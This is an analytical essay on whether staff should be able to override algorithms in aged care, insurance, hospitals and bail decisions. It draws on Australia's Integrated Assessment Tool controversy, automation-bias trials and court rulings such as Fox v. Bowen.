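Mr Doyle, an invented applicant, is 84 and has Parkinson's disease. He applies through My Aged Care, the government's entry point, where staff register him, screen him and refer him for an assessment. These steps come from the assessment manual of the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), which runs the system and pays outside organisations to do the assessments. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a report by Australia's national auditor, the ANAO. Outside hospitals, the average wait was 53.5 days.

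An assessor interviews Mr Doyle and records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire about his physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs and how urgently he needs help. The IAT combines 11 validated tools, according to *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, an April 2026 commentary in the Hindustan Times.

Two algorithms then process the answers. One sets Mr Doyle's funding level, and the other puts him in a priority category, which affects how long he waits for the money. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the system as rules-based, meaning it applies fixed instructions to the answers, whereas nH Predict makes its estimates from the records of earlier patients.

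According to the commentary, experts produced the scores behind the funding levels by estimating how much support a person with given answers would need. It says a better method would have been to assess many people, find out what care they needed, and then check whether that care produced good results. It reports finding no public evidence that anyone had done this.

Support at Home has eight ongoing levels, each with a quarterly budget, and three short-term classifications, including one for people with three months or less to live (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Support at Home program*, 2026). The ongoing levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and a one-level error can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. Hal Swerissen, a health policy researcher, told the broadcaster SBS that a one-level underestimate at the top of the scale means four fewer hours of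 care a week. His figure matches the A$20,000 if an hour of care costs about A$96.

Finally, a clinical assessment delegate, who exercises the government's legal power to approve care, issues the decision. SocialMag (2026), a French news site, reports that the professionals still help prepare the support plan and approve some services, within the limits the algorithms set. They cannot replace an automated result on eligibility, funding or priority.

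| Part of the assessment | What settles it | What staff may change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the IAT | The assessor's interview and observations | The answers, if they are inaccurate |
| Funding level | The classification algorithm | Nothing |
| Priority category | The priority algorithm | Nothing |
| Support plan | The assessor's judgement | The content, within the funding level |

### How the law fixes the result

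The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) states that delegates can approve an older person for every type of service and every classification level. Someone who read only that guide might conclude that delegates choose the level.

An internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a freedom-of-information release, explains why delegates don't have the final say over a person's classification level. Delegates approve access to services under section 65 of the Aged Care Act and decide the classification level under section 78. But a decision on the level must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, and for Support at Home an algorithm applies them to the assessment data. The delegate therefore makes the decision in law, but the rules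 determine what it must be. She has even less authority than a NaviHealth physician, who could refuse to sign.

A rule can forbid staff from overriding an algorithm without mentioning overrides, by prescribing how decisions must be made. Anyone checking a similar programme should therefore read the clause on how decisions are made before the job descriptions.

The government's main reason for the design is consistency. In *About aged care assessments*, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says that previous assessments were inconsistent and that the new system responds to a recommendation of the Royal Commission into Aged Care. The department also argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it fairly. Critics dispute how far money is the constraint. According to HeadTopics, a member of parliament pointed out that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion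 in the last financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, attributed the underspend to providers' lack of capacity.

Officials and ministers seem to have known about the ban before the programme began. According to the commentary, the government went against expert advice when it removed the power to override. Aged Care Guide, an information site for families, reports that officials admitted in a Senate hearing that nobody had consulted providers or consumer advocates beforehand. A campaign petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says released emails show that the department warned Rae three days before the rollout. The petition is partisan, and the emails themselves would be better evidence.

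The assessor can still influence the result through the answers they record. Suppose Mr Doyle can shower alone on a good day but needs help on a bad one. An assessor who fears that the algorithm will give him too little can record the bad day. That may well be the more accurate answer, but it may also be a way around the ban on overriding, and the file will not show that anyone disagreed with the result. A colleague who records the good day may get a lower level for the same man. The algorithm gives the same result for the same answers, so funding is consistent only if assessors answer consistently.

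Small errors can add up as well. If each of the 11 tools gave the right result 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95 to the power of 11). These figures are invented, and many errors would cancel out or be too small to change anyone's level. But an assessor who sees that the final level is clearly wrong can only correct answers, and she may not be able to trace the problem to one wrong answer.

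### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, investigates complaints about federal agencies. He opened an inquiry into the IAT in April 2026, after complaints rose. In his report, published on 26 October, he concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's results, even when they judge those results clinically inappropriate. The fullest press account is EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

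According to Orange City Life, a local newspaper, he said the department had failed to understand important parts of the law it had set up and might still not understand them. This is compatible with the petition's claim about a warning, since officials can know that assessors will have no override and yet misunderstand much of the surrounding law.

Anderson found that public information did not adequately explain how the IAT turns answers into results, and he called the tool a "technological black box". That phrase usually describes machine-learning models whose workings even their makers can't follow, but the IAT's instructions exist in writing and the department could publish them. The department released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, 20 days before the report. Anderson approved of the release but could not yet tell whether it would let independent specialists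 recalculate a person's result.

According to EconoTimes, Anderson also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, the inquiry into an automated scheme that had wrongly calculated welfare debts. One was for agencies to offer a route to review, explain automated decisions in plain language and publish the business rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

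His findings on assessors complicate the case for trusting their judgement. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in the Guardian, says that the department did not enforce the quality-control terms in its contracts with assessment organisations or verify that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Good overrides depend on competent assessors, so a government that restored the power without checking qualifications would replace the algorithm's untested decisions with the untested judgement of assessors.

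The department and its critics also disagree about testing. The department cites 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to change the classification algorithm. Aged Care Guide reports that the Senate heard nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Both statements can be true, because a trial of the questions can show whether assessors can use them without showing whether the final algorithm gives people the right amount of help. Anderson objected that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

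He did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy or establish how often people received a wrong result. Orange City Life reports him as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate, but without such a test he can only have been judging from complaints and other individual cases. SocialMag describes one complaint, about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. Her case shows why families are angry about the priority algorithm. Estimating how many people it gives the wrong priority would require clinical assessments of a large, representative group by assessors who had not seen the algorithm's results.

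Anderson made ten recommendations. The central one is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. He also asked for an independent clinical evaluation, a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer explanations of how to seek a review, and stronger audits.

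### Objections from assessors and applicants

There are fewer first-hand accounts from assessors than from NaviHealth's staff. Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), from the trade press, reports that assessors say the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the system, said she felt "fury" at seeing it turned into a prescriptive algorithm. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared it to Robodebt because assessors cannot override a result they disagree with.

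The law already establishes that, so assessors could help most by reporting how often they disagree with the result and by how much. Disagreeing by one level in one case in 200 would call for a different response from disagreeing in one case in five.

Requests for review are a poor substitute for that information. According to the commentary, about 800 people had asked for a review by April. If assessors were still working at the 2024–25 rate of more than 200,000 assessments a year, that is under 1% of the people assessed in those months. The share is probably higher for Support at Home, because some assessments are for other kinds of care. Applicants cannot see how the algorithm reached their level, and those who don't know which answer mattered have little basis for challenging the result. Errors could therefore be common even if complaints were minimal, as the minister had insisted.

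Aged Care Guide gives the results of 541 requests for review. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 24% of all 541. The 59% figure suggests that people with a strong case can often win. It is weak evidence about the accuracy of unreviewed decisions, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have a good reason. The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret, since some applicants may have got a fresh assessment and others may have given up.

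### The promised review routes

In July 2026 the government announced that delegates would be able to refer complex cases to the department when the IAT's result did not reflect a person's needs. CareVision, a software company that serves the sector, noted in *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) that officials were still working out the details. A further announcement followed on 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report. EconoTimes reports that a review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027.

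Such a route would replace a flat ban with a requirement to get permission, and its effect will depend largely on which cases the department accepts. Mr Doyle might not benefit, because his case is neither complex nor exceptional. He has a common disease and a funding level that is, say, one step too low, but he still loses thousands of dollars a year.

Anderson welcomed the October announcement but also wanted the law changed, and he doubted that the route announced in July would be enough. The department only "noted" his recommendation on overrides and pointed to its own narrower process. The health minister, Mark Butler, and Rae accepted that the system "isn't always getting it right" and promised to consider the report carefully. They have also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, which they expect to publish in the first half of 2027.

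Parliament has been more willing to restore the power to override. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, introduced a bill that would let assessors change a result when their clinical judgement shows it is inaccurate. According to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, the bill would also require notices to explain how assessors had used the tool, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment. According to the petition, the Senate passed an override bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. In November 2026 a Senate committee made 19 recommendations on Support at Home, including an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, so the ban was evidently still in force.

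### Arkansas in 2016

The US state of Arkansas had made a similar change ten years earlier. It pays for home carers for disabled and older people through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Until the end of 2015, a state nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to decide how many hours of help they should get. From January 2016, the nurse still visited and asked questions, but an algorithm used the answers to place the person in one of a fixed set of groups, which determined their hours.

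Colin Lecher described the results in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), an investigation for The Verge. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse could say only that the computer had made the cut.

The lawsuits revealed errors that nurses had no power to correct. A software company had installed a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes, and a separate coding error about cerebral palsy affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. The assessment questions could also produce misleading answers. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which was literally true, but a nurse with discretion over the hours would have recognised that it didn't mean the person needed less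 care.

Courts ruled against the state on procedure. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge held that the notices sent to people who lost hours did not explain the reasons well enough to satisfy due process. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the new method when it made the rule. A trial judge made the order permanent in 2018. None of these rulings required the state to let nurses override the algorithm. The state could have met both objections and kept its ban on overrides by announcing the same method properly and explaining each cut.

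### A sepsis alert and a survey of nurses

Hospitals can impose a similar constraint through a treatment protocol. *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Lisa Bannon, Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes an alert sent to Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Beebe said she was sure the alert was wrong. The algorithm had responded partly to a high white blood cell count, which is a sign of infection, but the patient had leukaemia, which can also raise the count.

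Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert. Beebe could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew blood from the patient, who turned out not to have sepsis. The blood draw carried a small risk of infection and added to his bill.

By her account, nurses needed permission to override an alert and risked punishment only for ignoring alerts, not for following false ones. A nurse who ignored a true alert might lose her job and her patient. There is a medical reason for some of this imbalance, because untreated sepsis kills quickly and an unnecessary blood test rarely does much harm. The protocol might therefore be sensible even if many alerts are false. Beebe also represents the nurses' union at the hospital, so she had an interest in the wider argument, but this does not make her description of the patient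 less credible.

Her union belongs to National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States. In June 2023, National Nurses United published a survey of 1,042 nurses. Bannon reports that 24% said a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices about matters such as care and staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override the decision, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor.

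The second set of percentages describes about 250 people. Roughly 43 of them could override, 78 could not and 85 needed permission, which leaves about 45 who gave some other answer or none. About 7% of everyone surveyed reported both a harmful prompt and a ban on overriding it.

A union can easily reach nurses who are worried about AI, and those nurses are more likely to answer a survey about it. Unless the union drew its respondents at random from all registered nurses, the 24% is not a reliable estimate for the profession. Even with a random sample of 250, the 31% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The answers also depend on how nurses understand their hospital's rules, which they may have heard from a supervisor and never read. Nurses normally need a doctor's approval for some decisions even when no algorithm is involved, so some of the 34% may be describing doctors'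 usual authority over nurses.

The survey is still good evidence that dozens of nurses believed they had to follow recommendations they thought harmful. To find out whether a particular hospital has such a rule, an investigator would need its written protocol, the steps for declining an alert, and the disciplinary records of nurses who declined one.

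## Deciding whether staff should be able to override

Staff do not always decide better than the algorithm, though those who object to a ban on overriding usually assume they would. An organisation choosing between advisory and binding use needs to know how often its staff are correct when they disagree with the model, and how much each kind of mistake harms the patient.

### The case for binding use

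Two women may have the same fracture, medical history and stairs at home. If staff can override the prediction, one may get 17 days of rehabilitation and the other 25, because the second has a more generous case manager or a son who rings the insurer every morning. A binding rule gives both women the same number of days, and staff cannot use it to favour people they like or people who complain effectively. This consistency was the Australian government's main reason for banning overrides.

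Discretion can also reintroduce prejudice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This helped widen the racial gap in incarceration after the scores were introduced. A binding rule would have prevented these overrides, though the scores themselves could still be unfair.

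An algorithm is also easier to correct than a workforce. Its owner can run it on thousands of old cases, find the patients for whom it makes poor recommendations, and change it for everyone overnight. To correct its staff's decisions, NaviHealth would have to retrain 2,000 case managers, and some of them would carry on as before.

Clinicians should probably worry most about the argument that their overrides can cause more errors than they correct. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Staff who spot half of its errors correct 50 of them. But if they also override 6% of the 900 correct recommendations, they introduce 54 new errors, and patients as a group would have been slightly better off if staff had followed every recommendation. A more accurate model is harder for staff to improve on. If the model makes only 20 errors in 1,000 cases, staff who catch half of them do more harm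 than good if they override more than about 1% of its correct recommendations.

### The case against binding use

People who meet the patient have information that the model lacks. Ross and Herman describe Dolores Millam, who broke her leg in 2020 and entered a Wisconsin nursing home after surgery. Her doctor had ordered her to keep off the leg for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days, and UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a couple of days after the predicted date, when staff were still moving her with a hoist. She stayed nearly three months, and her bill was almost $40,000, which a judge later told the insurer to pay in full. Anyone who read the doctor's order could have seen that 15 days was too short. But the outside reviewer who heard her appeal sided with the insurer, so a person with full authority to disagree can miss the same facts.

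When a model's recommendations are binding, its errors also repeat. Suppose clinicians would misjudge 8% of 10,000 patients and a model would misjudge 5%. The clinicians' 800 mistakes would be spread across all sorts of people, while the model's 500 may fall almost entirely on one group, such as patients who must not put weight on a leg, and staff who notice the pattern can do nothing about it. A repeated error is easier to find and fix than a scattered one if somebody collects the objections, but in Arkansas it took lawsuits.

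A third objection, which applies to length-of-stay models in particular, is that past stays partly reflect funding. Traditional Medicare pays the full cost of a nursing home stay only for the first 20 days. Tom Scully, NaviHealth's founder, recalled on a podcast that many Medicare Advantage patients used to stay 20 days because Medicare's rules allowed it. A model trained on such patients would learn to predict 20 days for some who needed 12 and for others who needed 35, so it could overestimate or underestimate how long a patient needs to stay.

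This weakens the argument from accuracy. Bail algorithms predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, which is what the law requires judges to consider. A length-of-stay model may predict stays better than any therapist but still be a poor guide to what patients need, because it doesn't predict need.

### What clinicians do with wrong advice

An override protects patients only if staff notice that the model is wrong. In a trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating such output critically. Half received error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*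 reports average scores of 84.9% for the physicians given error-free suggestions and 73.3% for those given some with errors, a gap of 14 points after adjustment.

Three of the cases were the same for both groups, so the gap on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. It would have been larger if everyone had looked at the suggestions, but only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But the comparison group had correct advice, which presumably helped them. The trial shows that trained physicians often fail to notice wrong advice when nobody is pressing them to follow it, though it cannot show that they would have done better without advice.

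A 2026 trial tested a remedy on 72 physicians who saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, this group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the suggestions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warning depends on the other models not making the same error as the first. Three length-of-stay models trained on the same insurers' records might all give Millam's 15 days a green light.

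Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were deliberately right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the two reported rates for the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions among those 40.

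| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |
| Nobody: suggestion always followed | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Requiring readers to follow every suggestion would have made the less experienced ones more accurate and left the very experienced ones about as accurate as they were, even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong. All three groups rejected about a fifth of the right answers, and so lost five or six of the 40 cases. By spotting wrong answers, the inexperienced readers gained only about two cases and the very experienced ones about five. But with binding suggestions, readers would also have got all 12 misleading cases wrong, and if those were the cancers, 70% accuracy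 would be a terrible result. The product was a sham and its error rate was artificial, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary practice.

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, showed 23 doctors, nurses and other professionals ten invented cases of patients with cancer and Covid-19. They also provided recommendations from a tool that estimates how severe the Covid-19 is. Two of the patients needed admission because of their cancer treatment, but the tool recommended discharge because it does not account for that treatment. In one case 65% of the professionals followed the recommendation, and in the other 48% did. No group worked without the tool, so it is unclear how many would have sent these patients home anyway.

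The tool had not malfunctioned. Its output was the answer to a narrower question than the one the staff had to decide, but about half of them treated it as if it settled the matter. Staff could easily make the same mistake with a predicted length of stay.

Specialists working within their own field may do better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported that 6.5% of a medical model's responses contained clinically significant invented details. They caught most of these, and doctors and the model together made fewer errors overall. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with 20 residents in which those further along in training were much less prone to automation bias, though the group was too small to determine how much less.

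Removing the computer would not stop staff from following bad advice. In the experiments reported in *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to reject inaccurate advice, whether they thought it came from an AI system or from another person. A case manager may be just as likely to follow a firm recommendation from a senior colleague as one from an algorithm.

### When overriding improves decisions

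Choosing between advisory and binding use requires comparing people who have a model's help with the model alone, but most experiments compare them with people who don't have that help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the authors checked only small samples by hand. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, the type most like a length-of-stay tool.

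Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covers mostly older kinds of AI and reaches the same conclusion. It pooled 106 experiments, and in nearly all of them a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. When the person alone was better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46 standard deviations.

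One of the studies they reviewed used the same procedure for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, an organisation has to find out whether its staff are better than the algorithm at judging when a rehabilitation stay should end, and it can't tell from how confident they are.

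In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied real overrides by bail judges in a large American city. They compared the share of each judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the share the algorithm would have produced by releasing the same proportion of defendants. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge who detains more people will have fewer failures without being any better at choosing whom to release.

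Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of defendants whom strict judges detain. The researchers could see roughly how those defendants behaved after release and extrapolate to the ones who were detained.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the others gave more weight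 to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher after a different defendant committed a serious violent offence while on release.

The study is the best evidence for binding use, though it also shows that a flat ban on overrides loses the judgement of the best judges. Its implications for nursing homes are less clear. A therapist who treats a patient every day probably learns more that is missing from the model's data than a judge does at a bail hearing. But most of the judges would presumably also have said they knew better than the algorithm, so therapists' confidence in their own judgement is weak evidence that their overrides would improve decisions.

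Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 an algorithm has given each call a risk score from 1 to 20. It flags the highest-risk cases for investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decline one. The county later discovered that a fault had been feeding the algorithm wrong inputs, often zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

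Staff investigated 66% of the flagged calls, so they overrode about a third of the flags despite needing approval. They investigated 57% of the flagged calls that the correct score would not have flagged. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they judged that more than half of those whose displayed score had been too low needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

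The last comparison is the most convincing because it relies on what social workers found in people's homes, not on the algorithm's own corrected score. But staff still followed most of the mistaken flags. The fault was also unusually easy to catch, since staff could still look up the right information in the county's records. They had learnt to make these decisions before the algorithm arrived, too. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both facts helped, and ask whether people hired later would do as well.

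### Two studies of discharge advice

In *Effects of patients' hospital discharge preferences on uptake of clinical decision support* (Cox, Leeds and colleagues, 2021), 38 medical students decided when to discharge eight surgical patients. Actors played the patients, using real medical records and a script that made them either eager or reluctant to go home. About half the students also had a tool that estimated the risk of readmission and recommended that they discharge the patient, keep the patient or use their own judgement.

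When the tool recommended discharge, students who had it discharged 58% of patients who were eager to leave and 38% of those who were reluctant. On days when it would have recommended discharge, students without it discharged 51% and 25%. So the tool affected students' decisions, but less than the patient's wishes did. Stays averaged 8.1 days with the tool and 8.8 days without it.

Supporters of binding use could point out that patients with identical records stayed about two days longer if they acted reluctant to leave, an inconsistency that a fixed rule prevents. Opponents could reply that a patient who says she feels too ill to leave has given the doctor information that isn't in her record. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers decided each readmission at random, using the tool's own risk estimate as the probability. A reluctant patient was no more likely to be readmitted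 than an eager one discharged on the same day, so listening to her could not have improved the result, though it might in a real ward.

In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Provider Use of a Novel Machine Learning Model*, Yang, Aphinyanaphongs and colleagues studied a tool in use in 2020 at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York. It identified Covid-19 patients who were unlikely to deteriorate within 96 hours and might be safe to discharge. Staff could choose whether to use it. Of the 159 who answered a survey question about whether they had used the tool, 38 said they had, and they reported less uncertainty than the others about caring for these patients.

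In ten interviews, doctors described forming their own view before looking at the score. If they thought a patient could go home but the tool showed high risk, they checked the data again or went back to talk to the patient. If they thought a patient was not ready but the tool showed low risk, they tended to discount the score. So doctors in this hospital used the tool mainly as a reason for caution, although its makers had designed it to identify patients who could go home.

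Yang and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better. Staff who chose to use the tool may have differed from those who didn't, and the doctors may have described their reasoning more favourably than it deserved. The doctors also had little chance to learn when they had been too cautious, since a patient kept in hospital unnecessarily usually gets better there. Still, the study describes advisory use as it is supposed to work, among doctors who wanted to free beds and had nothing to fear from disagreeing.

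### Oversight that only looks like a safeguard

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools. An agency that could not defend letting an algorithm decide alone can still adopt it by promising that a person will check every result. If people are bad at checking, the promise makes the tool look safer than it is.

Trained physicians missed errors that researchers had planted in the trials, which supports his premise. NaviHealth's assurance that physicians make every denial is a promise of this kind, and it doesn't show whether the predictions are any good.

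Allegheny County is a counterexample to Green's argument, because its staff did catch many wrong scores. If the scores had been binding, the fault would have decided those calls. But the county could not have known when it launched the tool that staff would catch these errors, and the evidence exists only because the tool malfunctioned. Green's argument still supports requiring an agency to show first that the tool is good enough to use, and then that its staff improve on it. It does not support banning overrides, which would leave a flawed tool running with nobody to stop it. The Australian Ombudsman asked for both an override and an independent clinical evaluation, which together address Green's concern better than either would alone.

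The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human tends to take the blame, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. Australia's assessment delegates are a close example, because the law makes them the decision-makers but also fixes what they must decide.

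In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright says the results fit the idea that a recommendation lowers a judge's liability for mistakes, but the study did not measure blame directly.

Both can be true if blame depends on whether the person followed the recommendation. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can cite that advice if the release goes wrong, but a judge who wrongly ignores the advice has no such excuse. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who said she would face discipline for wrongly overriding a sepsis alert, had no such excuse either. People in that position will override less often than they should, even if the rules allow it. Following a recommendation also protects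 staff from blame only if others know about it, so a patient who has never heard of nH Predict will blame the physician whose name is on the denial.

Taking away the right to override solves Elish's problem only if the organisation also takes the blame. An organisation that wants staff to be bound by an algorithm's recommendations should say openly that the algorithm decides, and take responsibility for the algorithm's errors.

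### Choosing an arrangement

Whether staff should be able to override depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as how many mistakes there are. Suppose that 1,000 patients reach their predicted discharge dates and 100 of them still need daily skilled care. Staff who can override extend the stays of 50 of those 100, but also extend 100 stays that could safely have ended. The overrides correct 50 mistakes and add 100, so a binding cut-off would lead to fewer mistakes overall. Patients are still better off with the overrides if ending a stay too early does more than twice as much harm as extending one needlessly.

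The insurer pays for needless extensions, while the patient bears most of the harm of leaving too early. An insurer that weighs these against each other on its own is likely to get the balance wrong, even if it is honest. Needless days also do patients some harm, since they keep people away from home and occupy beds that others need.

| Condition | Supports binding use | Supports an override | Ending a rehabilitation stay |
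|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A mistake is a small inconvenience | A mistake can cause lasting harm | Patients may lose care or their savings |
| Reversibility | Staff can undo it before it matters | Correction comes too late | An appeal can restore payment but not always health |
| Information | The record holds nearly everything relevant | Clinicians see things that the record omits | Therapists see the patient daily |
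| Skill at overriding | Measurement shows that overrides make results worse | Measurement shows that they help | Unknown |
| Who bears the errors | Mainly the organisation | Mainly patients | Patients if too early, the insurer if too late |

Binding use is defensible when most of these conditions favour it and someone has tested the model against the outcome that matters. For example, a hospital could reasonably let a prediction set the date it orders a walking frame, because a wrong date would only mean that the frame sits unused for a few days or someone has to ring the supplier.

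Requiring staff to get permission before overriding a recommendation makes sense when their skill varies a lot, as the bail judges' did, and when they can get an answer before the patient is harmed. Allegheny County's staff overrode a third of the algorithm's flags under such a rule, so requiring permission can still leave staff real discretion.

Public funding is a harder case than private insurance. If an Australian assessor raises one person's funding level, the money comes from a limited budget and someone else may wait longer, so errors in either direction harm patients. That strengthens the argument for consistency, but it doesn't justify banning overrides outright, because the stakes are high and nobody has shown that the algorithm measures need well.

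For ending a rehabilitation stay, four of the five conditions favour an override at least in part, and the fifth is unknown. If an insurer did measure its case managers' overrides and found them no better than chance, that would be a good reason to give the decision to someone who knew the patient better. It would not justify making the discharge date binding, because the date does not measure the patient's need.

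However, a prediction could reasonably bind the insurer in the patient's favour. The insurer could promise to pay at least until the predicted date, unless the patient recovers sooner and wants to leave. It would pay for some days that people did not need, and nursing homes would have a reason to use all of them. But those errors would cost the insurer money, which it could measure and recover by improving the model. Mrs Hale would then get her 17 days without argument, and after that someone who knew whether she could get to the toilet would make the decision.

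## Checking the arrangement against the law

The law limits an insurer's or public agency's choice between advisory and binding use. Some laws only require a qualified person to review a refusal, while others also list what that person must consider. Under European Union law, it matters whether the person had any real influence on the result.

Statutes, regulations and judgments bind those they cover. Guidance shows how the regulator reads a rule, but a court may read the same rule differently. Complaints and law review articles, however good, are only arguments.

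### Fox v. Bowen and rules of thumb

Long before nH Predict, private contractors decided which nursing-home patients traditional Medicare would pay for. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), the US District Court for the District of Connecticut found that about 98% of the 74,815 initial decisions made in the state between January 1977 and September 1979 were refusals. Patients asked the contractor to reconsider only 2.4% of the decisions. A legal aid group appealed 292 refusals of physiotherapy and eventually won 82% of the appeals.

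The contractors relied on rules of thumb. They stopped paying once a patient could walk 50 feet with supervision, refused therapy to people who could not yet put weight on a broken leg, and rarely paid for more than two weeks. Judge José Cabranes held that these practices broke Medicare's regulations, which require an individual assessment of each patient's need for daily skilled therapy.

He also held that they violated the constitutional right to due process. Courts decide this by weighing the patient's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the burden of a better procedure. A refusal could use up patients' savings or prevent their recovery, and the reversal rate suggested that many refusals were wrong. Assessing each patient would add little burden because the regulations already required it.

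The judgment ordered the contractors to give the treating doctor's orders "due consideration". If they refused payment despite those orders, they had to explain "with particularity" why Medicare did not cover the care. The patients had also wanted a presumption that Medicare pays whenever the treating doctor prescribes daily therapy. Cabranes found no legal basis for that and worried that doctors could then award benefits unchecked. He added that he was not saying most of the refused patients should have received coverage. The ruling therefore entitles patients to an assessment without giving their own doctors the final say.

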